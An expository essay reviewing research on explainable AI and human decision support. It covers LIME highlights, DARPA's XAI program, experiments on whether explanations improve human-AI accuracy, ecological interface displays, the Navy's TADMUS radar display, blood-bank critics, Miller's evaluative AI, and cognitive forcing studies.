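One common kind of explanation shows which parts of the input counted most. Suppose a program reads a beer review containing the words "superb" and "flat" and gives it a score of 0.80, where 1 means certainly positive. Deleting "superb" lowers the score to 0.35, deleting "flat" raises it to 0.92, and deleting both gives 0.47. These scores fit a simple sum in which "superb" adds 0.45 and "flat" subtracts 0.12. LIME, a popular method, makes many random deletions and finds the simple sum that best matches the scores.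 The screen then highlights "superb" in the colour for praise.

The reader learns only roughly which word counted most in this review, because LIME works from the program's inputs and outputs instead of recording its calculations, as a rule trace would. She also doesn't learn that the program might mistake "a superb way to ruin a meal" for praise.

### The DARPA program

According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), the agency wanted people who depend on an AI system to be able to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" it. An explainable system would therefore have to convey its strengths and weaknesses and how it would behave in future, as well as the reasons for a particular output.

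The program started in May 2017 and ran for four years. Eleven teams built systems for intelligence analysts, who have to decide which of the items flagged by software to pursue, although many are false alarms, and for operators, who have to decide which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. A twelfth team, from IHMC and its partners, studied the psychology of explanation. Clancey's page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists the team's members as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University and Clancey himself, who had noticed the gaps in MYCIN's explanations some forty years earlier.

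Gunning and Aha insisted that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation worked. Developers were to compare users who received full explanations with users who received partial ones or none. Other researchers have often been less careful. Ashley Suh, a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, worries that developers call their systems explainable without checking this with the intended users.

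### Explanation as the user's own work

The psychologists came to think that much of this research started from a mistaken idea of what explaining involves. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, call this idea "spoon feeding", in which the system generates and delivers an explanation, the user understands it, and her performance improves. The four team members wrote the paper with Tim Miller of the University of Melbourne, who has also proposed doing away with recommendations. The IHMC team was partly criticising itself, since Gunning and Aha credit it with a diagram of much the same sequence. But by October 2019, Hoffman's slides *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI* already contrasted explaining as an interactive process with explanations as statements.

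Hoffman and colleagues argue that people ultimately explain things to themselves. A user starts with some idea of how a system works, notices something that doesn't fit, revises her idea and tries it on the next case. A highlighted word or a chart is only material for this process. Whether it explains anything depends on what the user can do with it, so a developer cannot tell from the display alone whether it does.

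Suppose a reader thinks the beer program understands whole sentences. She then sees "superb" highlighted in a sarcastic review that the program got wrong, and begins to suspect that it mostly weighs single words. She can check by typing "not superb at all" and looking at the score, but not if the designers have given her only the highlight.

Hoffman and colleagues think it can be useful for people to see a system fail, especially in ways that no person would, such as mistaking a turtle for a rifle. They list fourteen questions that can make someone want an explanation. A highlighted word helps answer perhaps two of them: what the system just did and how it works. Users learn little from it about what the system cannot do, how to avoid its failures or what to do when it gets something wrong.

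Critics also question showing reasons with every output, because people mostly want an explanation when something has surprised them. If a system keeps learning after its release, its users may need a new explanation later.

This account draws on research into how students learn and on a collection of cases in which people explained complex systems to others. The paper offers its twelve principles as guidance and does not test them together. Building one's own understanding also takes effort, and Hoffman and colleagues concede that some users don't care how a system works and just want to do their work. That can be a sensible choice for someone who has a hundred reviews to sort quickly.

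### Measuring whether an explanation works

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed six things to measure. The first two are the quality of an explanation, judged against criteria such as brevity and clarity, and users' reported satisfaction with it. The other four are how well users understand the system, how curiosity leads them to look for explanations, whether they trust and rely on the system to the right degree, and how well users and the system perform together.

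These measures can give very different results for the same system. In his 2021 slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Matt Turek of DARPA describes a program that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in medical images and explains each reading by showing examples it has learned from. In a user study, radiologists predicted the program's answer better than they predicted whether the patient had the condition. They evidently understood the program fairly well, but a person can predict its answer without knowing whether that answer is right.

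Researchers also often measure how closely a machine's explanation resembles one a person would give. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility*, call this plausibility and argue that pursuing it is sometimes harmful and never makes a system more understandable. In the beer example, for instance, if the highlights always fall on the words a person would choose, the reader will find them convincing whether or not the program relied on those words.

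### Plausibility gaps

Klein uses "plausibility" in another sense, for a person's judgement of whether one event could have led to the next. *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023) describes how people explain a surprise by building a story that leads up to it step by step. They imagine each step in turn. When the causes they know about don't seem enough to produce the next step, they look for more information or make an assumption to fill this "plausibility gap". If filling the gaps becomes too much of a strain, they lose faith in the story and try another. They stop when the whole story seems plausible.

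Klein and colleagues apply this model to the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which was carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilot at the controls climbed so steeply that the aircraft stalled and fell into the ocean. The gap in this story is that it doesn't explain why a trained pilot would keep climbing when a stall warning had sounded.

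On their account, he apparently believed that the aircraft's software made a stall impossible, which was true only while the sensors worked. The stall warning also stopped when the aircraft became very slow and came back when the crew lowered the nose and picked up speed, so the correct action seemed wrong. "The autopilot disengaged because of ice" is true, but it does not resolve this confusion. A highlighted word in an AI explanation can likewise be accurate but unhelpful.

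The evidence for the model is thin. The paper's senior author alone reviewed written accounts of 23 cases, drawn from a convenience sample of 73, and tried to imagine himself as the person seeking to understand each one. The team also acknowledges that others explain the crash differently, for instance by the pilot's inadequate training, so more than one story can fill the gap.

A plausible story can also be false. In 1988 the captain of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was an airliner or a military plane about to attack. According to Klein and colleagues, he found the evidence against the airliner story harder to explain away, so he rejected that story and shot down what was in fact an Iranian airliner. If people stop looking once a story seems plausible, a machine's explanation could make them stop too soon.

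### Do explanations improve joint accuracy?

Several early experiments appeared to show that explanations help people make better decisions. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was generally much more accurate than the people, and more accurate alone than when people used its help to decide. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. On such a task, anything that makes people accept more of the AI's answers will raise their score, even if they cannot tell which answers are wrong.

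Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as the people. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions like those in American law school admission tests. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. The team recruited 1,626 people online, with about 100 completing each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was either words highlighted by LIME or a phrase chosen by an expert for the reviews, and a short written argument for the logic questions.

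On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw LIME's highlights for the AI's answer scored 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the other two tasks, explanations also brought no significant improvement over showing confidence. Expert explanations of the reviews did not do significantly better than LIME's, so the crudeness of LIME's highlights probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

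The averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a loss of just over five percentage points on the other eight would cancel a one-point gain on those 42. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues later found a similar pattern of reliance with language models.

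The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about these, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily recognise the AI's mistakes on this task and learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after every review whether they had been right, which would have helped them learn, whereas a doctor may wait weeks for that feedback or never get it.

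*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers another reason why results differ between tasks. It reanalyses a study of fake reviews and the experiments on the tone of reviews. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's accuracy at spotting fakes, since few people know which words give away a fake. Explanations did little for judgements of tone because almost anyone can already tell whether a reviewer liked a beer, so the explanations added hardly any information.

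Findings also conflict for other kinds of explanation. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites an experiment on predicting incomes in which examples of other cases helped people when the AI was right. In another, on stock trading, examples made people more likely to follow a confident but wrong AI than rules or lists of features did.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026), the largest recent comparison, pools 16 conditions in which people received advice with an explanation, covering 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. Much of this evidence was already available, since the data include the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and a study of fake hotel reviews. But the data also include a study of expert dermatologists, who were no more accurate when the AI explained its advice than when it gave the advice alone.

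*Beyond AI advice* also tests a method that combines judgements made independently by people and the AI. It was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons, and it gave the dermatologists a gain of 3 percentage points. It did worse on the fake hotel reviews, because people's own judgements there were barely better than chance. These results suggest that, for people with relevant expertise, recording their judgement before they see the AI's may matter more than explaining the AI's judgement to them.

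Modern language models can write explanations that are far more fluent than highlights, but fluency may not help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people (30%) who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among those who also saw a neutral explanation and lower among those whose explanation was written to persuade. This analysis was exploratory, and groups of this size allow only a rough estimate of the difference.

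Turek's summary of the DARPA program is more favourable. The program's user studies had 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of whom took part unsupervised, for instance online. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only on tasks hard enough for them to need the help, and the effort of interpreting the explanations could hinder them.

Turek also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues found on two of their three tasks. The slides don't give the supporting figures. The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement, as the book reviews suggest, and in the program's first phase each team chose its own. The number of participants cannot resolve the disagreement without separate results for right and wrong answers, which Joint Activity Testing would require.

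### Explanations for developers, regulators and the public

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), restates the program's goal as helping end users understand, trust and manage AI. Yet some of the clearest gains Turek reports were for developers. One team used explainable AI techniques to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same sort of evidence as in training. The team then corrected the classifier's predictions accordingly, without any user having to read an explanation. This raised its accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

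Joint accuracy is also the wrong test for readers who are not deciding whether to accept each of the program's answers. A regulator may need to know whether a bank's program makes its decisions on lawful grounds. Someone refused a loan may want to know what counted against her, so that she can correct a false record or appeal. Hoffman and colleagues accept that people in different roles need different explanations, and add that some need to understand a system well enough to explain it to others.

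But these readers need the explanation to be accurate. If LIME's approximation picks out the wrong factor, the applicant may spend months correcting a record that made no difference, and the regulator may approve a program that should have failed. Explanations can mislead developers too. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them.

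### Teaching people where a system fails

Mueller's group tried teaching people about a system's failures before they used it. In *Explicit Rule Learning* (2023), a dissertation supervised by Mueller, Linja developed short tutorials built around rule cards. A learner might read on a card that a program tends to mistake a handwritten 4 for a 9 when the top of the 4 is closed. Learners then practise on examples with feedback and take a test in which they predict what the program will do.

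Linja ran four studies with a program that reads handwritten digits and a fifth with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. For the fifth, she gathered problems that drivers had reported on social media and wrote cards about how the software handled lanes and about its timid approaches. She compared ways of training people by how accurately the trainees predicted the system's behaviour. In the Tesla study, she also measured their trust before the study, after the training and after the test.

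This approach addresses questions about failure that a highlighted word doesn't answer. But predicting a system's behaviour tests only whether the user understands it, and the formula for joint accuracy shows how much more a tutorial has to achieve. In the earlier example, the machine was right 90% of the time and the pair 89.4%. Suppose a tutorial covers half of the machine's errors, and the user now rejects 90% of those while still rejecting 50% of the others. She then catches 70% of all the errors, and joint accuracy rises to 90.6%. If the tutorial also makes her reject two more of every hundred right answers, because they resemble the failures on the cards, joint accuracy drops to 89.9%, slightly below the machine alone. A useful card therefore has to describe a failure precisely enough that she doesn't mistake right answers for it.

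A tutorial can cover only the failures its author knows about. Hoffman and colleagues also want users to be able to look for a system's limits themselves, by changing a case slightly and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, a loan officer could raise an applicant's income a little at a time until the program approved the loan. If an extra ten dollars changed the answer, she would know to look at that application more closely. Hoffman and colleagues think such comparisons are most useful to someone who already knows how the system normally behaves.

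Turek describes a tool from Carnegie Mellon University that shows what this kind of exploration can achieve. An attacker can tamper with a classifier so that it makes mistakes whenever a hidden trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears in an image. The tool generates altered images that fool the classifier. The user looks for a likely trigger in them, then tests it on other images. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better at this task than the available automated systems.

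That user was looking for a known kind of fault and had time to experiment. A nurse during a shift has neither advantage, so a hospital would have to give her time to explore the program beforehand. It would have to do so again after each update, which can remove a failure she has learned to expect and introduce one she has never seen.

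## Displays and critics that leave the first judgement to the person

With tutorials and explanations, the machine still answers first. A designer can instead let the person judge first and use the machine to support her judgement. In *Paradigms for Intelligent Interface Design*, a 1997 handbook chapter, Emilie Roth, Jane Malin and Debra Schreckenghost sorted intelligent interfaces into three paradigms. In the first, the program is a cognitive tool that a person uses to solve a problem herself. The sketching version of the flight planner would count as such a tool. In the second, the person and the program share the task as partners, as in the research on team players. In the third, the program is a representation aid, a display that makes the important relations in a problem visible without stating an answer.

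A representation aid helps people assess a situation, and it may need no artificial intelligence at all.

### From meters to shapes

Control rooms traditionally had a separate meter for each sensor. To show the problem with this, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, imagine someone tying a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms. She cannot see the shoe and has only fifteen meters, which give the three coordinates of each arm, each lace and the shoe. She would have to do a lot of geometry to work out how the knot was progressing, and she might not realise that a lace had snapped. Putting the same fifteen readings on a computer screen would not help her.

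The Canadian engineer Vicente and Rasmussen compared such meters to a ruler. A ruler measures only length, so to find the area of a triangle you have to know the formula and do the calculation. They wanted displays that directly show the quantity people care about.

For example, if water flows into a tank at 12 litres a second and out at 9, the tank should gain 3 litres a second. On a conventional display, the operator has to subtract the outflow from the inflow, then watch the volume long enough to see whether it is rising at that rate.

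A representation aid can draw the inflow as a horizontal bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, on the same scale and starting from the same left edge. A line joins the right-hand ends of the bars. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the water level should stay constant. When the inflow is greater, the top of the line leans to the right and the level should rise. The operator can see whether the lean of the line agrees with the movement of the level without having to subtract one flow from the other.

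Suppose the line leans to the right as before, but the tank is losing 1 litre a second. Then 12 − 9 + 1 = 4 litres a second are missing, so either the tank is leaking or a sensor is wrong. The display doesn't show which, but the operator can see that something is wrong and investigate. If she closes both valves and the level keeps falling, she should suspect a leak.

The designer of this display only had to know that water doesn't disappear, which remains true whatever goes wrong, so she didn't have to think of leaks. An expert system for the same tank would have needed a rule about leaks, and without one it might have kept recommending adjustments to a working valve. Representation aids like this are therefore one of the school's main answers to brittleness.

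In ecological interface design, Vicente and Rasmussen decide what to display by drawing up a means-end hierarchy, with the plant's purposes at the top, its mass and energy balances below them, and its pumps and valves lower still. An operator who sees that a balance is off can look down the hierarchy for equipment that might restore it. She is free to choose how to restore it, whereas a screen designed around one procedure may make any other harder to follow.

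But she can use only what the designer chose to include. In the shoe example, lace tension would help reveal a broken lace, but none of the fifteen meters measures it. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that a display based on the hierarchy should still let operators cope with abnormal conditions, because a plant's original design limits what anyone can do about a fault. They concede that a fault that changes the plant's structure could make some undisplayed property important.

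### Comparisons with conventional displays

Vicente (1991), in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, compared two displays for DURESS, a simulated plant with two water reservoirs. One showed only the state of the physical equipment, while the other also showed functions such as the balances. Novices and experts in the theory of such systems watched normal runs, faults and random behaviour on the displays, then had to diagnose what had happened and recall the state of the plant.

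Vicente tested recall because psychologists had found that experts remember meaningful situations in their own field especially well. He concluded that the results were consistent with the fuller display supporting problem solving better, because it more closely matched how the experts thought about the plant. This is indirect evidence, since an operator's job is to control a plant rather than remember it.

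A practical objection is that these displays depend on relations between readings, and real sensors are noisy. If each flow meter in the tank example can be wrong by half a litre a second, the apparent gain of 3 litres could be anything from 2 to 4. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, tested this by gradually adding noise to some of the sensors in a later version of DURESS. At every level of noise, people with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than those with the other display. The result counters the objection for that simulated plant, although reaching a target quickly is easier than diagnosing a fault nobody has seen before.

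Bennett and Flach's (2019) review, *Ecological Interface Design*, found that such displays had been remarkably successful at improving performance where physical laws govern the work, as in process control. Researchers had largely ignored work that depends on people's intentions, such as searching for information. The most ambitious attempt to support judgements about intentions came from the US Navy.

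### A display for radar tracks

The Navy began its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress program, TADMUS, after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A year earlier, the captain of the USS Stark had made the opposite mistake, judging an approaching aircraft harmless before it hit his ship with missiles. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, cite both disasters as the reason for the program. A decision aid that only made captains quicker to fire might have saved the Stark, but it would have made shooting down another airliner more likely.

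A radar track is the record of a detected object's position and movement, and it is often ambiguous. According to Hutchins and her co-authors, officers generally don't consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat and worry more about one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between. An aircraft at low altitude may slow down to aim a weapon or for an innocent reason. About twelve such variables bear on the judgement, and two or three are seldom enough to settle it.

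The program's researchers studied how captains and their tactical action officers, who direct a ship's weapons, made these judgements. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that officers matched events to a familiar pattern in 87% of their exchanges of information about the situation, and built a story to explain events in 12%. They chose 94% of their actions by recognising which tactic the rules of engagement called for. This was close to what Klein had found among fire commanders, so the team made his theory central to the design. They built displays to help officers recognise a situation, rather than a program to score their options.

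In simulator tests with existing equipment, experienced officers confused track 7003 with track 7033 and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Crew members on the Vincennes had also reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. The new display therefore plotted each aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its history whenever an officer selected it. An arrow beside the altitude showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

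Another panel, called the basis for assessment, showed the evidence for and against treating a track as a threat, a non-threat or an unknown. It also listed what the officer would have to assume to accept each reading. For example, to call an aircraft a threat he might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon, and seeing this assumption could prompt him to send a friendly aircraft to look. The team hoped the panel would stop officers from holding on to their first impression.

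The system ranked the tracks by priority and made its own threat assessment, so it was not purely a representation aid. An officer who looked at these first could have been influenced by them, much as the pilots were by the proposed routes. The officers who tried the system asked to be able to override both.

### The trial with naval crews

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the system with eight expert teams in a simulated combat information centre. Each team worked through four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with only the usual displays and two with the system added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

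At set times, the teams named the tracks that most concerned them, and the researchers compared their choices with those of five independent experts. With the new display, teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenarios. There was little difference by the end, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious. Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They warned or illuminated (aimed a radar beam at) about as many tracks with the display as without it, so it did not simply make them more aggressive.

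The teams talked less with the display, mainly because they no longer had to read basic data out to one another. They asked slightly more often which track an order referred to, although this could have been chance. Morrison and colleagues think officers had become more precise about tracks, which made vague orders stand out.

These results are encouraging and come from people who knew the job well, but there were only eight teams, and the researchers could not measure what each panel contributed. The officers mostly used the panels that gave a quick summary of a track. Support for the evidence panel, which was aimed most directly at preventing another Vincennes, therefore comes mainly from the officers' opinions. They rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, and found it most helpful when the data conflicted and they had time to study it.

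The trial also compared working with the new display to working without it. No team used a version that just identified which tracks were threats, so we can't tell how much of the display's success came from leaving the judgement to the officers.

### Critics

A critic is a program that comments on a person's plan without supplying its own. One example is the hypothetical program that only reminds a doctor of organisms her prescription does not cover. A critic needs less knowledge than an oracle-style aid because it can detect that a plan breaks a rule without being able to produce a good plan. This makes critics attractive in fields too open-ended for anyone to write down everything a program would need to know.

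Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues tested a critic with hospital blood-bank staff and published the results in 1999 as *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*. Before a transfusion, a technologist may have to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that could attack donated red cells. She mixes the patient's serum with a panel of test cells that carry known markers, called antigens, and sees which cells react. If a cell carrying the K antigen does not react, she can usually rule out the antibody to K. If she rules out the antibody to E even though every cell carrying E reacted, a critic can point out the mistake before she goes further.

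Guerlain and colleagues had two groups of technologists solve four cases, one group with the critic and one without any decision support. The group with the critic misdiagnosed fewer cases, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than five times in a million.

Guerlain and colleagues also included a case that was partly outside the program's competence. Even on this case, the group with the critic tended to do better, although the difference was not statistically significant. Examining the evidence before the program commented on it may have protected the technologists from the kind of harm that the flight planner appeared to cause. But one case in one experiment cannot establish this, and the researchers compared the critic with no support, not with a program that gave its own diagnosis.

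A critic can comment only once the person has done something, so its comments may come too late to be useful. If most of them are false alarms, the person may start to dismiss them all.

### What these designs cost

Representation aids and critics leave most of the work with the person, so an employer who wants to save on staff has less reason to buy them. They are also slow to design. Before building their display, the TADMUS researchers analysed officers' decisions, ran baseline tests and consulted experts. They still had to drop one panel, which compared a track with the typical profile of a threat, because officers disliked it and did not use it as intended. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) later wrote in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* that significant work remained on designing such systems and training people to use them. *Beyond Ecological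 Interface Design* (2014) acknowledges that many attempts to apply the ecological approach outside process control raised concerns about usability.

A novice needs more knowledge to use a display that shows a problem's structure than to follow an instruction. The line above the tank means little to someone who doesn't know why the level should follow it. Vicente and Rasmussen designed for experienced, rigorously trained operators, and thought that even these operators would need instruction to deal with unfamiliar faults. Still, some parts of these displays may help beginners more than experts. Morrison and colleagues suspected that less experienced officers would have gained more from the Navy's display, because the expert teams in their study already managed well without it.

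### Machine learning and representation aids

The tank display works because inflow, outflow and volume are physical quantities connected by a physical law. Most of the numbers inside a neural network trained to classify radar tracks have no agreed meaning, and no known law fixes how they should relate to one another when the network classifies a track correctly. A designer could draw them as bars, but the officer could not tell a healthy pattern from a faulty one.

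Showing the network's output, "threat: 0.8", as a long red bar doesn't solve this problem, because the bar still gives the officer an answer and has no visible relation to anything he could check it against.

A learned model can supply data to a representation aid if it estimates something with an agreed meaning. Suppose engineers cannot fit a meter to a tank's inlet pipe, so they train a model to estimate the inflow from the sound of the pump. The model estimates 12 litres a second and the outflow meter reads 9, but the tank is gaining 1 litre a second instead of 3. The operator can see that these figures are inconsistent, and can suspect either a leak of 2 litres a second or a bad estimate. She can do this without knowing how the model or the outflow meter works.

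This check fails if an error in the model cancels out the leak. For example, if the tank is leaking 2 litres a second and the model underestimates the inflow by the same amount, the display looks normal. The engineers could cause this by accident if they let the model use changes in the water level as an input. The model might then learn to give whatever inflow fits the level, and the display would hide every leak.

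No comparable law determines whether a pilot means harm or a borrower will repay a loan. A learned model could still help by finding evidence for each possibility, but nothing on the screen would look wrong if the model left some out.

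## Evidence and questions in place of a recommendation

A doctor choosing between diagnoses has no physical law to check a machine's answer against, but a program can still help her examine her own ideas. Woods found a model for such help in Alty and Coombs's study of human advisers working with computer users. In the better sessions, the adviser and the user both went outside their own fields to work out what the problem was, rather than the adviser just delivering a solution.

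Suppose a historian asks for more disk space because her program keeps running out. A good adviser asks what the program does instead of just doubling her space. He learns that it saves a new copy of every census record each time it runs, so she needs a small change to the program rather than a larger disk. He might also warn her that a second program reads the old copies, so deleting them will cause trouble. Woods concluded that good advice helps a person "develop or debug a plan of action", partly by helping them decide which questions to ask.

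### Evaluative AI

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) proposed a version of this for modern AI called evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering and recommends none. Miller introduces it with two imaginary friends. Bluster tells you what to do, then justifies it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it, but never gives you an answer. When listeners at a talk had to choose between the two, three out of more than 100 preferred Bluster.

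The proposal rests partly on Klein's finding that experts consider options one at a time. Miller also cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every diagnosis did not do much better. The best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A program therefore need not suppress a doctor's first hunch, provided it makes the contrary evidence easy to find.

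A program that makes recommendations usually explains only what it recommends. If a doctor prefers another diagnosis, she can learn why the program rejected it, but not what evidence supports it. Miller wants her to be able to see the evidence for and against any option, in whatever order she likes. He intends this for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where she has time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in large numbers.

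### A skin lesion, step by step

Miller's example is a program that helps diagnose skin lesions from an image and some details about the patient. There are seven possible diagnoses. The table shows a doctor who suspects melanoma, a dangerous cancer, using a recommending program and an evaluative one. The three highlighted diagnoses and the evidence about basal cell carcinoma, a more common and usually less dangerous cancer, come from Miller, but the rest of the table is invented.

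| Step | The recommending program displays | The evaluative program displays |
|---|---|---|
| She enters the image and details | "Basal cell carcinoma", supported by the lesion's position on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding | All seven diagnoses, with melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis in bold as the likely ones |
| She considers melanoma | Reasons why basal cell carcinoma fits better | For: asymmetric shape, recent change of colour. Against: scarring |
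| She considers basal cell carcinoma | The same supporting features as before | For: position, colour, scarring, bleeding. Against: asymmetric shape, itching, recent change of colour |
| She decides | Buttons to accept or reject the diagnosis | An empty box for her diagnosis or next step |

The recommending program never shows her that two of the features that count against its answer are also evidence for melanoma. She may notice this herself, but the evaluative program shows it to her. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind, which displays evidence for and against different diagnoses of skin cancer images.

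One way to measure such evidence is to compare how common a feature is with and without the disease. Suppose 40% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, but only 10% of other lesions do. Bleeding then multiplies the odds of basal cell carcinoma by 4. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of that number, which is +2 in base 2. If an asymmetric shape and a recent change of colour each halve the odds, their weights are −1 and −1. The total is 0, so the three features together leave the odds unchanged. Adding the weights is correct only if the features are independent once the diagnosis is known. If the growth that changed the lesion's shape also changed its colour, the program counts the same evidence twice.

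If all the diagnoses are equally likely at the start, the one with the highest total evidence is the one the program would have recommended. A doctor who adds up the evidence can therefore work out the recommendation the designer left off the screen, and may follow it as readily as if it had been displayed.

### Two tests with different results

In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues had 302 people judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, would sell for a low, medium or high price. Each person judged 12 houses from six features, such as age and location. One group saw a model's answer and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence but not the answer. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no answer. The researchers picked the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

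People who saw the evidence about every price agreed with the model's wrong answers 53% of the time, compared with 74% for people who saw its recommendation. They also agreed with slightly fewer of its right answers, 76% compared with 82%. Le and colleagues scored people's probability estimates with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Giving 80% to the right answer scores 0.04, and giving 80% to a wrong one scores 0.64. The average score was 0.267 with the full evidence and 0.290 with a recommendation.

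This is an improvement, but only if the model is wrong often enough. If the model is right with probability p, then in every hundred answers, showing the evidence instead of the recommendation loses 6.6p correct ones and stops people from following 20.6(1 − p) wrong ones. The two are equal when p is about 0.76. Above that accuracy, showing the evidence would leave people with fewer correct answers, unless they treated a better model differently. The true limit is probably lower, because someone who avoids the model's wrong price can still pick another wrong one.

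*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such improvement. Kornowicz had 375 people in Germany estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about each. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to £6. The model was right about 15 of the 20 people in the pool he drew cases from. One group worked alone, and the other four respectively saw the model's estimate, the evidence, both, or two buttons that revealed the evidence for and against. The last arrangement was closest to Miller's proposal, because people chose what to look at.

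That group had the worst average Brier score, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people working alone and 0.173 for those who saw only the estimate. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The differences among the five groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI did harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit either. Only 57 of the 91 people with buttons opened the evidence in every round.

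The accuracy of the models may explain part of the conflict. Kornowicz's model was right 75% of the time, and even on generous assumptions, the benefit that Le and colleagues found would disappear at about that accuracy. His task also left little to explore because it had only two possible answers. Evidence against a high income is evidence for a low one, whereas Miller's doctor has several diseases to compare. Miller had in mind experts making decisions with serious consequences, and neither experiment involved such people or such decisions.

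### Answering before the machine does

A designer can keep the recommendation but delay it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such delays, which they call cognitive forcing, with 199 people recruited online. Participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but 25% of the time it missed the right ingredient. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

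When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people in the forcing groups and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Over all the meals, it made almost no difference. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and a gain of 19 points on those should have raised the total by nearly 5, so people in the forcing groups must have benefited less from the AI's correct suggestions.

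Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three kinds of forcing. Their results support making people think before they see a suggestion, but don't show that committing to an answer is better than waiting half a minute.

In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if the clinician or a language model assesses a case first. Each assessed the case independently, and the model then wrote a comparison that pointed out where they disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians scored 85% when the model's assessment came first and 82% when their own did, a difference that could be due to chance. Those with conventional resources scored 75%, and the model alone scored 90%. Order may have mattered little because judging first mainly protects people from a machine's errors, and this model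 made few.

### Learning from an explanation

People might also keep their skills if a program makes them do some of the work. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this with questions about which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each idea, such as avocados being a significant source of fat, came up in three questions. People answered the first and third alone and had help with the second. The researchers measured learning as the improvement from the first question to the third, as a share of the improvement possible.

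In the first experiment, people who saw a recommendation and an explanation did better while they had the help, but learned no more than people who were only told whether they had been right. The result was the same in the second experiment, where people answered before seeing the recommendation and explanation. In the third, people who saw the explanation without the recommendation achieved 34% of the possible improvement, compared with 14% for those who were only told whether they had been right. A replication supported this result.

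Answering before seeing the machine's answer is not enough to make people learn, because they can then accept or reject that answer without reading the reason for it. If they see only the reason, such as "avocados are a significant source of fat," they have to think a little to connect it to the meals on the screen.

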